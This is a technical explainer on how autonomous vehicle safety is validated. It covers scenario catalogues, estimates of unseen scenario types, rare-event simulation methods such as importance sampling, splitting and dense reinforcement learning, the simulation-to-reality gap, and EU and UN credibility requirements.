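If a fraction *u* = 2 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters involve new types and the car fails in one out of 10 million encounters with known types, the share of failures caused by new types depends on how often the car fails on them. At one failure per 1,000 encounters with new types, they cause two-thirds of all failures. At one per 100,000, they cause only about 2%. A car that brakes for any large object in its path may handle most new objects without recognising them. But the Good–Turing estimate does not give the failure rate on new types, and engineers cannot test types they have not found. They could keep some known types out of development and test the car on those, though these may be easier than the types nobody has found.

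### Finer types, different answers

Suppose the engineers now divide each type by light and weather, which leaves many types with only a few examples. If 600 types appear exactly once, the estimated chance of a new type rises from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³, even though the road and the car haven't changed. The estimate would rise to 100% if they recorded enough detail to make every encounter unique, and fall to zero if they put every encounter into a single type.

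Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, demonstrate this effect outside driving. They measure the probability of meeting a state that has fewer than a chosen number of examples in the data. In 1,533 recordings of two people wearing motion sensors, they first defined states by activity alone, then added the sensor's tilt, and then the intensity of movement. The number of states rose from 14 to 44 to 78, and the probability of meeting a poorly supported state rose too. With a still finer definition, the probability of meeting a state with fewer than five examples was about 95%. They found a similar figure for diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions.

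A high figure is unsurprising with so few data and such fine categories. The calculations also use each state's observed share as its probability, so unseen states get a probability of zero. The results therefore measure how thin the data are for states already seen, not how much is missing.

The way scenarios are divided into classes can also change how much risk a rule allows. Myers and Saigol propose a fixed limit on serious outcomes per hour for each class, and divide it by how often the class occurs to get the acceptable failure rate per encounter. If a class is split into two equally common halves, each half gets the full hourly limit but occurs half as often, so the acceptable failure rate per encounter doubles. A maker could therefore get a failing system to pass by dividing its scenarios more finely. Dividing a fixed total limit among the classes avoids this problem.

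Myers and Saigol say their process works best when the scenarios within a class are about equally demanding for the car. This is a sensible guide to how finely to divide the scenarios, because a pass in one is then some evidence of how the car would do in the others. But a maker can only find out which scenarios are equally demanding by testing, and the answer may change with the next software release.

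### The descriptor nobody included

A more serious problem is that tests can cover a catalogue completely even though it lacks the descriptor that matters. Suppose the catalogue describes pedestrians by age, posture, speed, distance and light, and the tests include every combination. Coverage is then 100%, even if the detector has trouble with yellow clothing, as an early perception system did. Good–Turing estimation doesn't help, because engineers file the person in yellow under "adult crossing in daylight", a type they have seen thousands of times.

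One remedy is to add descriptors after incidents. Under the French approach, analysts take a scenario from an accident or driving database and try to describe it with the existing descriptors. If they can't, they add a descriptor, and if a value lies outside the expected range, they widen the range. They then combine the new entries with all the old ones, so one accident can generate many new scenarios. DGITM used accident databases this way to extend its first list.

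DGITM's list of 120 scenarios includes some rare hazards but omits others that driverless cars have met on the road. It draws on early public reports from large-scale driving in the United States, and it includes a pedestrian whom another vehicle hits and throws into the car's lane, as in the Cruise crash a few months earlier. But it has no scenario in which the person is trapped under the stopped car, and DGITM says it did not consider dangerous stops. A car could therefore handle all 120 scenarios and still pull over with someone underneath. The list also includes oil on the road and burning vehicles but no flooded road, the hazard that prompted one of Waymo's recalls in 2026.

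If a maker learns which descriptors are missing from incidents, somebody may be hurt before the descriptor is added. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the triggering conditions have a heavy tail, finding enough of them may cost too much. A required coverage percentage would also discourage makers from adding descriptors. If a maker adds clothing colour as a descriptor with ten values, and all its earlier tests used one colour, its coverage of pedestrian scenarios falls from 100% to 10%, although it now understands the risk better.

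Another remedy is to let a model find the descriptors. A neural network can convert each recording into a list of numbers, and software can group recordings with similar numbers. Engineers can then look for groups with few tests, including groups that nobody thought to name. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) reviews methods that group scenarios by predefined features and states that the groups cover the range of scenarios only if the features are complete. Learned features reduce this problem but do not remove it. A network trained on the positions and speeds of road users has no information about clothing. A network trained on camera images might have it, but could discard colour if colour did not help with its training task. If engineers use the car's own perception model, it may group the person in yellow with the road signs, repeating the mistake they are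 trying to find.

Failures within a well-tested scenario type can also reveal a missing descriptor. If a detector misses three of 1,000 pedestrians in apparently identical conditions, engineers can look at what those three have in common. They might notice that all three wore yellow clothing and add that to the catalogue, but only if the failure is common enough to appear in their tests.

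## Estimating rare failures in simulation

A simulator lets engineers stage millions of encounters without putting anyone at risk. Whether the car fails exactly as often in simulation as it would on the road is a separate question. Even if it does, engineers still have to show that it meets a target such as the 4 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per encounter from the risk-budget example, and collisions that rare seldom occur by chance.

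### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest method is to draw encounters at random from the distribution of real traffic, run each one and count the failures. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the number of runs needed to estimate a small probability *p* with relative standard error ε:

N ≈ 1 ÷ (p × ε²)

Estimating a failure rate of *p* = 4 × 10⁻⁵ with an error of 10% takes 2.5 million runs, about 100 of which would fail. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the target, the makers would need an estimate under about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵. The zero-failure rule requires only 75,000 runs, but a car with half the permitted failure rate would have a 22% chance of completing them without a failure.

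If each run lasts ten seconds, 1,000 computers working in real time would finish 2.5 million runs in about seven hours. That is practical for one scenario, but the makers must test many scenarios and repeat the runs whenever the software changes. Systems that drive from camera images also need a rendered scene, and O'Kelly and colleagues found that rendering made their simulations about 15 times slower. A target of 4 × 10⁻⁸ would take 2.5 billion runs.

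### Importance sampling

Engineers can save runs by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Let P(x) be the probability of encounter *x* in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. The failure rate is the sum of P(x) over all encounters in which the car fails. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ q(x) × [P(x) ÷ q(x)], summed over encounters that fail

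The failure probability is the average, over runs drawn from *q*, of a score that equals P(x) ÷ q(x) if the car fails and zero otherwise. Engineers therefore draw *n* runs from *q*, add up P(x) ÷ q(x) for the runs in which the car fails, and divide by *n*. The estimate is correct on average as long as *q* gives some probability to every encounter in which the car could fail.

Suppose the child steps out at very short range in one encounter out of 1,000, and the car then hits her 4% of the time. It never hits her at longer range. The true rate is 0.001 × 0.04 = 4 × 10⁻⁵. Engineers now make half of the test encounters short-range ones, so each failure gets a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. In 10,000 runs they would expect 5,000 short-range encounters and 200 collisions, which gives

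200 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁵

The relative standard error is about 7%. Reaching 10% would take 4,900 runs, about 500 times fewer than plain sampling.

### Learning where the danger is

In this example the engineers knew that short range was dangerous. With a trained planner and hundreds of variables they usually don't know what to favour, so they let an algorithm find out. The cross-entropy method does this in rounds:

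1. Draw encounters from the current distribution, starting with real traffic.
2. Score each run by how close it came to a crash, for example by the shortest time to collision.
3. Take the most dangerous 1% or so, and shift the distribution so that it produces encounters like these more often.
4. Repeat until dangerous runs are common, then draw a final sample and weight each failure as before.

O'Kelly and colleagues applied this method to a six-vehicle scenario on a 2 km stretch of Californian motorway. They learned the behaviour of the other five vehicles from recordings of real traffic, and the search covered about 500 variables. They tested two learned driving systems, one that used laser scans and one end-to-end system that also used camera images. The learned distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling, depending on the system and the danger threshold.

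The gain in precision was more modest. For the laser-based system at the strictest threshold, 100,000 runs from the learned distribution gave a probability of 19.8 ± 8.9 per million, compared with 20 ± 14.1 for 100,000 plain runs. Learning that distribution had also taken 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have given a standard error of about 5.8 per million. The method is worthwhile for rarer events, or when the search is short, as it was for the camera-based system (20 rounds of 1,000 runs).

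### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, which engineers also call subset simulation, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A crash requires a near miss, and a near miss requires a close approach, so the probability of a crash is a product:

P(crash) = P(close approach) × P(near miss, given a close approach) × P(crash, given a near miss)

The adaptive version chooses the levels as it goes:

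1. Run a batch of encounters drawn from real traffic and rank them by danger.
2. Keep the most dangerous tenth, say, and discard the rest.
3. Refill the batch with copies of the survivors, altering each copy at random in a way that respects the traffic distribution and keeps it at least as dangerous as the current threshold.
4. Repeat until enough of the batch consists of failures, then multiply the proportions.

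If engineers keep a tenth of the runs in each of four rounds and 40% of the final batch fails, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.4 = 4 × 10⁻⁵. With 3,750 runs per batch, or about 19,000 in all, the relative standard error would be 10% if the runs were independent. But the copies resemble the runs they came from, so getting the error down to 10% takes more runs than this.

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) used splitting to estimate how often OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system, fails in simulation. It counted a run as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. OpenPilot failed in about one in 10,000 ten-second runs, or once per 1,250 miles. Splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of ten for the rarest events, but plain sampling was more efficient for events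 more common than about one in 1,000. The failure rate is a poor guide to the product's performance on the road, because the simulated car had no radar and no driver to take over.

The failures were still informative. Many happened in heavy rain or with low sun on the camera. In one, the perception system correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car in front, but the planner made poor use of that information and accelerated into the car. Testing perception and planning separately would not have exposed this failure.

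### Dense reinforcement learning

The largest published speed-up comes from Feng, Sun and colleagues in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the surrounding traffic to test the car. Most vehicles behave as they would in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them may make a hostile manoeuvre, such as a sudden cut-in. A neural network sets the probability of that manoeuvre. Each crash is then weighted, as in importance sampling, by the product of the probability ratios at every time step.

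Such a network is hard to train because almost nothing dangerous happens in ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the remaining ones together. This removed 99.8% of the time steps in the basic experiment, which covered 400 metres of driving on a two-lane motorway.

| Two-lane motorway, 400 m per test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic |
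|---|---|---|
| Crashes per test, before weighting | 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.21 × 10⁻³ |
| Tests needed for the same precision | 190 million | 91,000 |

The required precision was a 90% confidence interval of ±30% of the estimate, or a relative standard error of about 18%. The team also ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic, and the weighted results agreed with these on the types and severity of crashes. Few studies of rare failures include such a check, because it requires running the many ordinary tests that the method is meant to avoid.

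The same trained traffic also worked on a second driving system without retraining, again cutting the number of tests about a thousandfold, which would help a company that updates its software often. On test tracks, where a real car drove among virtual vehicles, estimating the crash rate took 156 tests on a motorway course and 117 on an urban one, compared with more than 20 million each in ordinary traffic. The experiments varied road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not weather, so the crash rates leave out failures that only rain or glare would cause.

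### Finding failures without a rate

Adaptive stress testing also uses reinforcement learning, but its purpose is to find likely failures rather than to estimate how often they happen:

1. At each time step, an agent adds a disturbance, such as an error in the perceived position of another vehicle.
2. The agent earns more reward for likely disturbances than for unlikely ones.
3. If the run ends without a collision, the agent pays a penalty that grows with the distance by which the vehicles missed each other.
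4. Over many runs, the agent learns disturbances that cause a collision while remaining as plausible as possible.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on a commercial planner for driverless lorries from Torc Robotics, which funded the work. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the lorry while the algorithm distorted its perceived position. They also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far:

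| Method | Runs | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

The 2,000 plain runs show only that, by the zero-failure rule, the planner fails in fewer than 1.5 encounters per 1,000 under the assumed perception errors. The 94.6% measures how well the stress-testing agent has learned to cause crashes, and would be no lower if such crashes were much rarer on the road. The agent also kept finding variations of the same failure, and relied on much less likely perception errors than the diffusion model did. Four of the diffusion model's nine collisions were physically unavoidable by the time the lorry could have braked, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

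Under the same plain sampling, a simple textbook driver model crashed in 40% of runs. Many earlier demonstrations used such models, so their success was weak evidence that the methods would work on a commercial planner. Warner and colleagues show that the methods can at least find failures in one.

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, argue that finding a failure proves little about a car in a city, where some failure always exists, and that the rate matters more. Their own method estimates a rate by replacing the sharp thresholds of splitting with gradual ones. For a per-scenario target the distinction is decisive:

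| Method | Gives a failure rate? |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Yes |
| Importance sampling, including the cross-entropy method | Yes |
| Multilevel splitting | Yes |
| Dense reinforcement learning with weighted crashes | Yes |
| Adaptive stress testing | No, only failures |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | Not by itself, but it gives a varied sample of failures |

### Learned planners and generated scenarios

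Much of the newest work uses generative models to create dangerous traffic for learned planners. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) matches ordinary traffic scenes with similar real crashes and uses those crashes to guide a traffic simulation. The simulation produced more than 4,000 crashes and near misses, which showed the differences between five planners more clearly than ordinary driving data did.

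*CriticalScenes* (2026) uses generated scenarios for training. After training on them, an expanded version of the SparseDrive planner crashed in 28.2% of runs on a separate crash benchmark, compared with 52.7% for the original. Expansion alone raised the crash rate to 57.0%, so the improvement came from the training. A second planner, UniAD, barely improved, from 66.7% to 65.2%. The benchmark consists of emergencies, and nobody has weighted them by how often they happen, so these figures are not crash rates for ordinary driving. SparseDrive's improvement could mean a large reduction in crashes on the road or almost none, depending on which emergencies it learned to handle.

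*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) similarly criticizes studies that report failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect real-world outcomes. It describes a set of 52 scenarios of which only four were distinct. The rest differed only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive. Duplicates like these give one weakness too much influence on the result.

### From scenarios to overall risk

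To get from scenario results to an overall risk, engineers weight each result by exposure and severity, as in a risk budget. The EU guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues also asks for simulated sensor limitations to follow statistical models validated for the system. Op den Camp and de Gelder would obtain exposure from continuous data uploaded by vehicles on the road. An invented example with three scenarios shows how the weighting works:

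| Scenario | Encounters per hour | Collisions per encounter | Deaths per collision | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child steps out from behind a van | 10⁻³ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Car cuts in at close range | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.5% | 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Person lying on an unlit road | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 40% | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |

The total is 1.05 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, and the rarest scenario accounts for three-quarters of it. Halving the error in the cut-in estimate would hardly make the total more accurate, even though that failure is the hardest to simulate by plain sampling. Engineers should use their simulation runs on the scenario with the person lying in the road.

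But suppose the exposure figure for that scenario comes from four encounters in 200,000 hours. Its 95% range runs from about 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the total could be anywhere from 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, and more simulation would not narrow this range.

Errors in the traffic distribution within a scenario matter just as much. If children step out at very short range in three encounters per 1,000 instead of one, the true collision rate in the earlier example is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, three times the target. Engineers who learn this later can reuse their 10,000 runs by changing the weight from 0.002 to 0.006. A small dataset is usually not enough to find such an error, because failures depend on the extremes of the distribution. Suppose the car fails only when another driver brakes unusually hard, and braking follows a normal distribution. If the engineers underestimate its standard deviation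 by a tenth and calculate a failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, the true rate is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴.

Norden and colleagues accept that no search algorithm can correct for an unrealistic model of traffic, though a search may still find real weaknesses. Sinha and colleagues point to the more cautious option of calculating the worst failure rate over a range of plausible traffic distributions. A narrow range may leave out the true distribution, but widening it may make the target impossible to meet.

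### The failure region nobody sampled

Importance sampling can also give a badly wrong answer when the traffic distribution is exactly right. In the example of the child behind the van, the perception model might also miss one child in 25,000 at longer range, perhaps because of her clothing. The true collision rate would then double to 8 × 10⁻⁵. Only 5,000 of the 10,000 test encounters are long-range, so there is an 82% chance that none of them shows the problem. In that case, the engineers would report 4 × 10⁻⁵, with a 95% interval of about 3.4 to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. The interval is narrow because it reflects only the 200 failures they saw.

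If one long-range failure turns up, its weight is about 2, a thousand times that of the other failures, and the estimate jumps to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the correct rate over many repetitions, but a company that runs the test once will probably get an estimate that is too low.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the effect on a two-variable problem with two separate failure regions and a known answer. A cross-entropy sampler that could concentrate on only one region underestimated the failure probability by about 50%, although its reported relative error was generally below 5%. Splitting underestimated it by 30–40%. The failures in this problem were far rarer than any in road safety, but the argument does not depend on how rare they are.

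The 2018 motorway experiment may show a trace of this. For the camera-based system, the cross-entropy estimates were lower than the plain ones at all four danger thresholds. At one threshold, the cross-entropy estimate was 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ and the plain estimate was 4.3 × 10⁻⁴. The thresholds share the same runs and the errors are large, so this could be chance. Feng and colleagues saw a clearer case when they let the traffic network learn from tests that it controlled itself. The network underestimated the crash rate, so they collected the training data with a fixed policy instead.

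### Mixed proposals and certified bounds

One defence is to draw runs from a mixture, with one part aimed at each known failure region and another part for ordinary traffic. If a fifth of the runs are ordinary, no weight can exceed 5, which limits how much a surprise failure can distort the estimate. In the two-variable problem, a sampler with two parts came close to the right answer. The ordinary runs can also reveal unknown failure regions, but engineers need 75,000 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 25,000 encounters. That is still far fewer than 2.5 million runs, but it loses most of the 500-fold reduction.

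Arief and colleagues propose a certified upper bound instead. It rests on the assumption that if the car fails in one situation, it also fails in any situation that is more extreme in every variable:

1. Collect safe and failed runs with any search method.
2. Count a situation as safe only if it is milder in every variable than some run that was safe.
3. Train a neural network to draw a simpler boundary that still counts everything else as a possible failure.
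4. Find the most likely points along that boundary, aim one part of a mixture at each, and estimate the probability of the whole enlarged region.

The region contains every real failure, so its probability is an upper bound on the failure rate. In a test where a simple driver model followed a car that changed speed at random, Arief and colleagues needed about 1,000 runs, or 400 seconds, to check whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸. They estimated that plain sampling would take 3.7 months.

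This assumption, like DGITM's inference from severe scenarios to milder ones, suits braking distances much better than it suits trained perception models. The bound is guaranteed only if the assumption holds.

The bound also weakens quickly as variables are added. Suppose a safe run lies at 90% of the range of every variable. It rules out failures in 81% of the possible situations if there are two variables, 21% if there are 15, as in the car-following test, and practically none if there are 500. The remaining situations count as possible failures until more runs rule them out, so a safe car may be unable to pass.

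Ordinary importance sampling can also become unreliable with many variables, because each run's weight is the product of one ratio per variable. Ratios of just 1.05 in 500 variables multiply to about 40 billion, so a single run can dominate the estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues kept their calculation stable by restricting how far the sampler could move from real traffic, which also limited how much danger it could add. Feng and colleagues changed the behaviour of one vehicle at a few moments, so most of their ratios stayed at 1. That works well if one hostile manoeuvre is enough to cause a crash, but less well if a failure needs several unusual things at once. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use subset simulation in their testing, and also name the large number of variables as a key limitation.

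## Whether simulated results hold on the road

Sampling methods can estimate a failure rate in a simulator precisely, but the estimate is useful only if the car would fail about as often in the same encounters on the road. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish false confidence, when a simulator misses real failures, from false alarms, when it produces failures that would not happen on the road. One simulator can do both. If it misses 20 real collisions and produces 20 false ones, the total is right, but engineers will spend their time on faults that would not occur on the road instead of those that would.

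### Where the errors come from

| Source of error | Example | Matters most for |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | A simulated child has a sharper outline than a camera would record at dusk | Perception |
| Vehicle dynamics | The simulated brakes act sooner than the real ones | Planning and control |
| Other road users | Simulated drivers always make room for a merging car | Planning |
| Timing | The software runs on a faster computer than the one in the car | Both |

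Timing is easy to overlook. In the example of the child behind the van, the car has only about one second to respond. If the simulator pauses while the software computes, the simulation omits a delay of 0.2 seconds, during which the real car would travel 1.5 metres.

A planner that receives a correct list of objects can be tested without any images, so errors in simulated sensor data don't affect it. An end-to-end system is exposed to all four kinds of error.

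*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which compares track tests with simulations, notes that a GPS error can make the real car start in a slightly different place. To remove such differences, the team fed the conditions measured on the track back into the simulator. They ran each test five times because identical simulations can give different results.

### Replaying recorded traffic

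In log replay, engineers run new software on recordings of real drives. The simplest version feeds recorded sensor data to the perception model and checks what it detects. The images are real, so this is a good way to test perception on situations a fleet has already encountered.

Counterfactual simulation uses a recording or reconstruction to work out what would have happened if the car had driven differently, as in Waymo's tests on reconstructed fatal crashes. Plain log replay becomes unrealistic once the car leaves its recorded path, because the camera images don't change to match its new position and other people don't react to it.

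Suppose the recorded car drove at a steady 15 metres per second, with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed. In replay, the new software brakes at 3 metres per second squared, but the follower keeps its recorded speed and hits the car after 3.7 seconds. This collision is a false alarm, because any attentive driver would have braked. Replay can also give false confidence. If a recorded driver slowed down because the car signalled early, that driver will still slow down when the new software signals late, and a dangerous merge will look safe.

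The problem grows with time. In the braking example, the car is 1.5 metres behind its recorded position after one second and 13.5 metres behind after three. Replay is therefore more reliable for the first moments of an emergency than for a long manoeuvre.

Engineers can replay recorded road users in simulation or replace them with models that react. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on nuPlan, a public driving dataset. At intersections, their results for whether the time to collision fell below one second had a correlation of only about 0.43, so replay explained less than a fifth of the variation in the reactive results. This doesn't show that the reactive results were right, because the road users in those simulations were also models.

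### What regulators ask of a simulator

The EU regulation requires manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible. In the guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues, much of which comes from NASA and aviation practice, the manufacturer's work includes the following:

1. Management: record the version of every tool and model, the source of the input data, and the qualifications of the staff.
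2. Description: state what the simulator is for, what it assumes, and where it stops being reliable.
3. Verification: check that the code calculates the model correctly, put limits on numerical errors, and find out which inputs affect the results most.
4. Validation: compare the results with physical tests, using different scenarios from those used to tune the simulator.
5. Uncertainty: estimate how far errors in the inputs could shift the results, for example by running the simulation many times with slightly different inputs.

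The guidance recommends validating each part of the simulator as well as the whole. Engineers first move the simulated car along a recorded path and compare its sensor data with the real data. They then compare what the perception system detects in each case, and finally let the ADS drive. Where perception is critical, the guidance calls for the most realistic sensor models, since a simple model may only pass on the true positions of objects.

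The guidance sets no general pass mark, because simulators and their uses vary too much. It describes four increasing levels of reliance on simulation: becoming familiar with the system, choosing critical tests, replacing some physical tests, and replacing physical certification tests altogether. But the regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, does not allow approval based on simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests within the ODD. These include a pedestrian dummy crossing at a walking pace of 5 km/h, so a child running out from behind a van would need an additional test.

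The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 also requires test environments, including virtual ones, to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The simulation company rFpro says in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft global rules require manufacturers to document their assumptions and numerical errors and to explain any differences between simulated and real results. rFpro benefits from such rules, but the requirements it describes closely match the EU guidance. In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The approval authority therefore largely decides whether a simulator is good enough.

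### What a validation result looks like

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, sent identical commands to a small model car and its simulated copy. These are the average turning radii:

| | Real car | Simulated car | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 1.14 m | 0.98 m | 14% |
| Left turns | 1.79 m | 0.98 m | 45% |

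Unlike the simulated car, the real car steered differently to the left than to the right. The team suspects that the simulator was tuned on right turns. Engineers who had validated it only on right turns would have expected an error of about 14% on left turns too, but the error there was three times as large.

The EU guidance therefore asks manufacturers to state the range of conditions over which they validated the simulator and how far outside that range they intend to use it. Such extrapolation, like DGITM's inference from severe scenarios to milder ones, is much more reliable for braking distances than for perception.

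A poor simulator can also pass a statistical test. One option in the guidance is a t-test, which treats the simulator as accurate unless there is strong evidence against it. With five real stops and five simulated ones, and stopping distances that typically vary by 0.3 metres, the simulator passes unless the two averages differ by more than about 0.44 metres. A simulator that stops the car 0.4 metres too soon on average would therefore pass. In a close encounter, that error could make a collision at about 5 mph appear as a near miss in simulation. Fewer tests make it even easier to pass. A better rule would set the largest acceptable error beforehand and require the manufacturer to show that the true error is smaller.

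### Matched tests with a model car

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco also let two driving systems steer the model car around obstacles on indoor tracks. The modular system located obstacles with a depth sensor, while the end-to-end system used a camera. The team repeated the real runs in full simulation, with a real car receiving simulated sensor data, and in "mixed reality", where software adds virtual objects to the real car's sensor data. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the track:

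| Test | Real | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy layout, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy layout, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard layout, modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Hard layout, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Unfamiliar room, modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |
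| Unfamiliar room, end-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

Full simulation underestimated some failure rates and overestimated others. On the hard layout, it missed the modular system's failures, while the end-to-end system failed every time. A team relying on those results to choose between the two systems for that layout would have picked the wrong one. In the unfamiliar room, simulation missed the end-to-end system's failures.

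To find the cause of the failures, the team gave the modular system's planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, and the typical gap between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres, which showed that perception had caused the failures. Using a real car with simulated sensors did not fix the end-to-end results, which also suggests that the sensor data mattered more than the vehicle dynamics.

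With so few runs, a split as uneven as 4 of 8 against 0 of 8 would happen about 8% of the time even if the modular system's real and simulated failure rates were equal. On the same assumption, the end-to-end system's result on the hard layout would happen under 1% of the time. Mixed reality matched every count, but 4 failures in 8 runs fit a true failure rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%, so the match is rough. Mixed reality also needs a physical car driving in real time, so it cannot supply millions of runs. The obstacles never moved, so the experiment did not test simulated road users, and a model car indoors is very different from a robotaxi in traffic.

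Few studies connect these kinds of error. In the 2026 survey of 235 studies by Lambertenghi and colleagues, only 61 reported measurements from more than one of four categories: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that shows only that its images look more realistic does not establish whether the car drives differently.

### Learned simulators

Engineers have traditionally built simulated streets from hand-made models of objects and physics. Newer simulators learn from recordings. Some reconstruct a recorded scene so that engineers can view it from a new position, which removes part of the log-replay problem. Others, called world models, generate scenes that nobody recorded. Waymo's world model, announced in February 2026 and built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, produces both camera and laser data.

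Luo and colleagues, most of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, measured the realism of a reconstruction simulator by comparing real drives with simulated versions of them, using 138 pairs at intersections and 75 on curvy roads. The correlation between real and simulated values was above 0.9 for both the closest distance to another vehicle and the distance from the centre of the lane.

This is encouraging for ordinary driving. But the same software drove the car in both versions, and each simulation began from the recorded scene, so much of the agreement may come from the car following nearly the same path past the same vehicles. A high correlation under these conditions doesn't show that the simulator stays accurate when new software swerves. Constant errors also don't lower the correlation, so a simulator whose only error was adding two metres to every distance would still score 1.

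Generated scenes are harder to check because they have no real counterpart. Engineers can measure how closely the images resemble real ones overall, but it is more relevant to test whether the perception model makes the same mistakes on both. They can do this by generating copies of recorded scenes, though a match on those copies is weak evidence about scenes the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado. A world model trained on the same recordings as the perception model may also have the same gaps. If people in yellow clothing are rare in the recordings, they may be rare in the generated streets too.

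One template in the EU guidance gives its lowest rating to models that fit data without representing the underlying physics, because they usually work only within the range of that data. Many learned simulators would probably score badly. A low rating seems harsh for camera images, where a learned model may be far more realistic than a hand-made one, but fair for anything outside the training data.

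### Correcting a simulator with paired tests

Engineers don't need a perfect simulator if they can measure its error. They can run a small number of encounters both on a track and in the simulator, then use the differences to correct a much larger number of simulated runs. Luo and colleagues use a statistical technique for this called control variates:

corrected average = real average in the pairs + β × (simulated average in the extra runs − simulated average in the pairs)

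The weight β depends on how closely the two sets of results agree. Prediction-powered inference is a similar method that uses a model's predictions in place of simulated results. With *n* pairs, *k* extra simulated runs and a correlation of ρ, the best choice of β gives

variance = (variance from the real tests alone) × [1 − ρ² × k ÷ (k + n)]

For an invented example, suppose engineers stage 200 encounters with a pedestrian dummy, chosen at random from the range they want to cover, and record whether the car detects it late. They repeat each one in the simulator:

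| | Late in simulation | On time in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Late on the track | 14 | 10 |
| On time on the track | 2 | 174 |

The car is late in 12% of the track tests and 8% of their simulated copies. In 20,000 further simulated encounters it is late in 10%. With β = 1 for simplicity, the corrected rate is

12% + (10% − 8%) = 14%

The extra runs suggest that the 200 track encounters were slightly easier than average, so the estimate goes up. Its standard error falls from 2.3 percentage points to 1.7, as if the engineers had run about 360 track tests instead of 200.

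The gain was much larger in the intersection data, where 781 extra simulated runs cut the variance of the average closest distance by 83%. Real driving alone would have needed about 800 events to match that precision, instead of 138. When Luo and colleagues tried the method on a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance fell by less than 1%. The method does little harm when the simulator is poor, but it doesn't help much either.

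### Why the correction fails for rare collisions

Now suppose the engineers want to show that the car has fewer than 4 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per encounter. None of the 200 pairs contains a collision, real or simulated. The 2.5 million extra simulated runs contain 50 collisions, a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The measured difference between track and simulator is zero, so the corrected estimate equals the simulator's rate. The usual formula also gives the correction an uncertainty of zero, because the difference is zero in every pair.

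By the zero-failure rule, 200 pairs show only that the simulator misses real collisions in fewer than 1.5% of encounters, a limit 375 times the target. Simulated collisions already account for half of the target, so the engineers would have to show that missed collisions add less than 2 × 10⁻⁵, which takes 150,000 pairs without a missed collision. Testing the car without a simulator would take 75,000 encounters.

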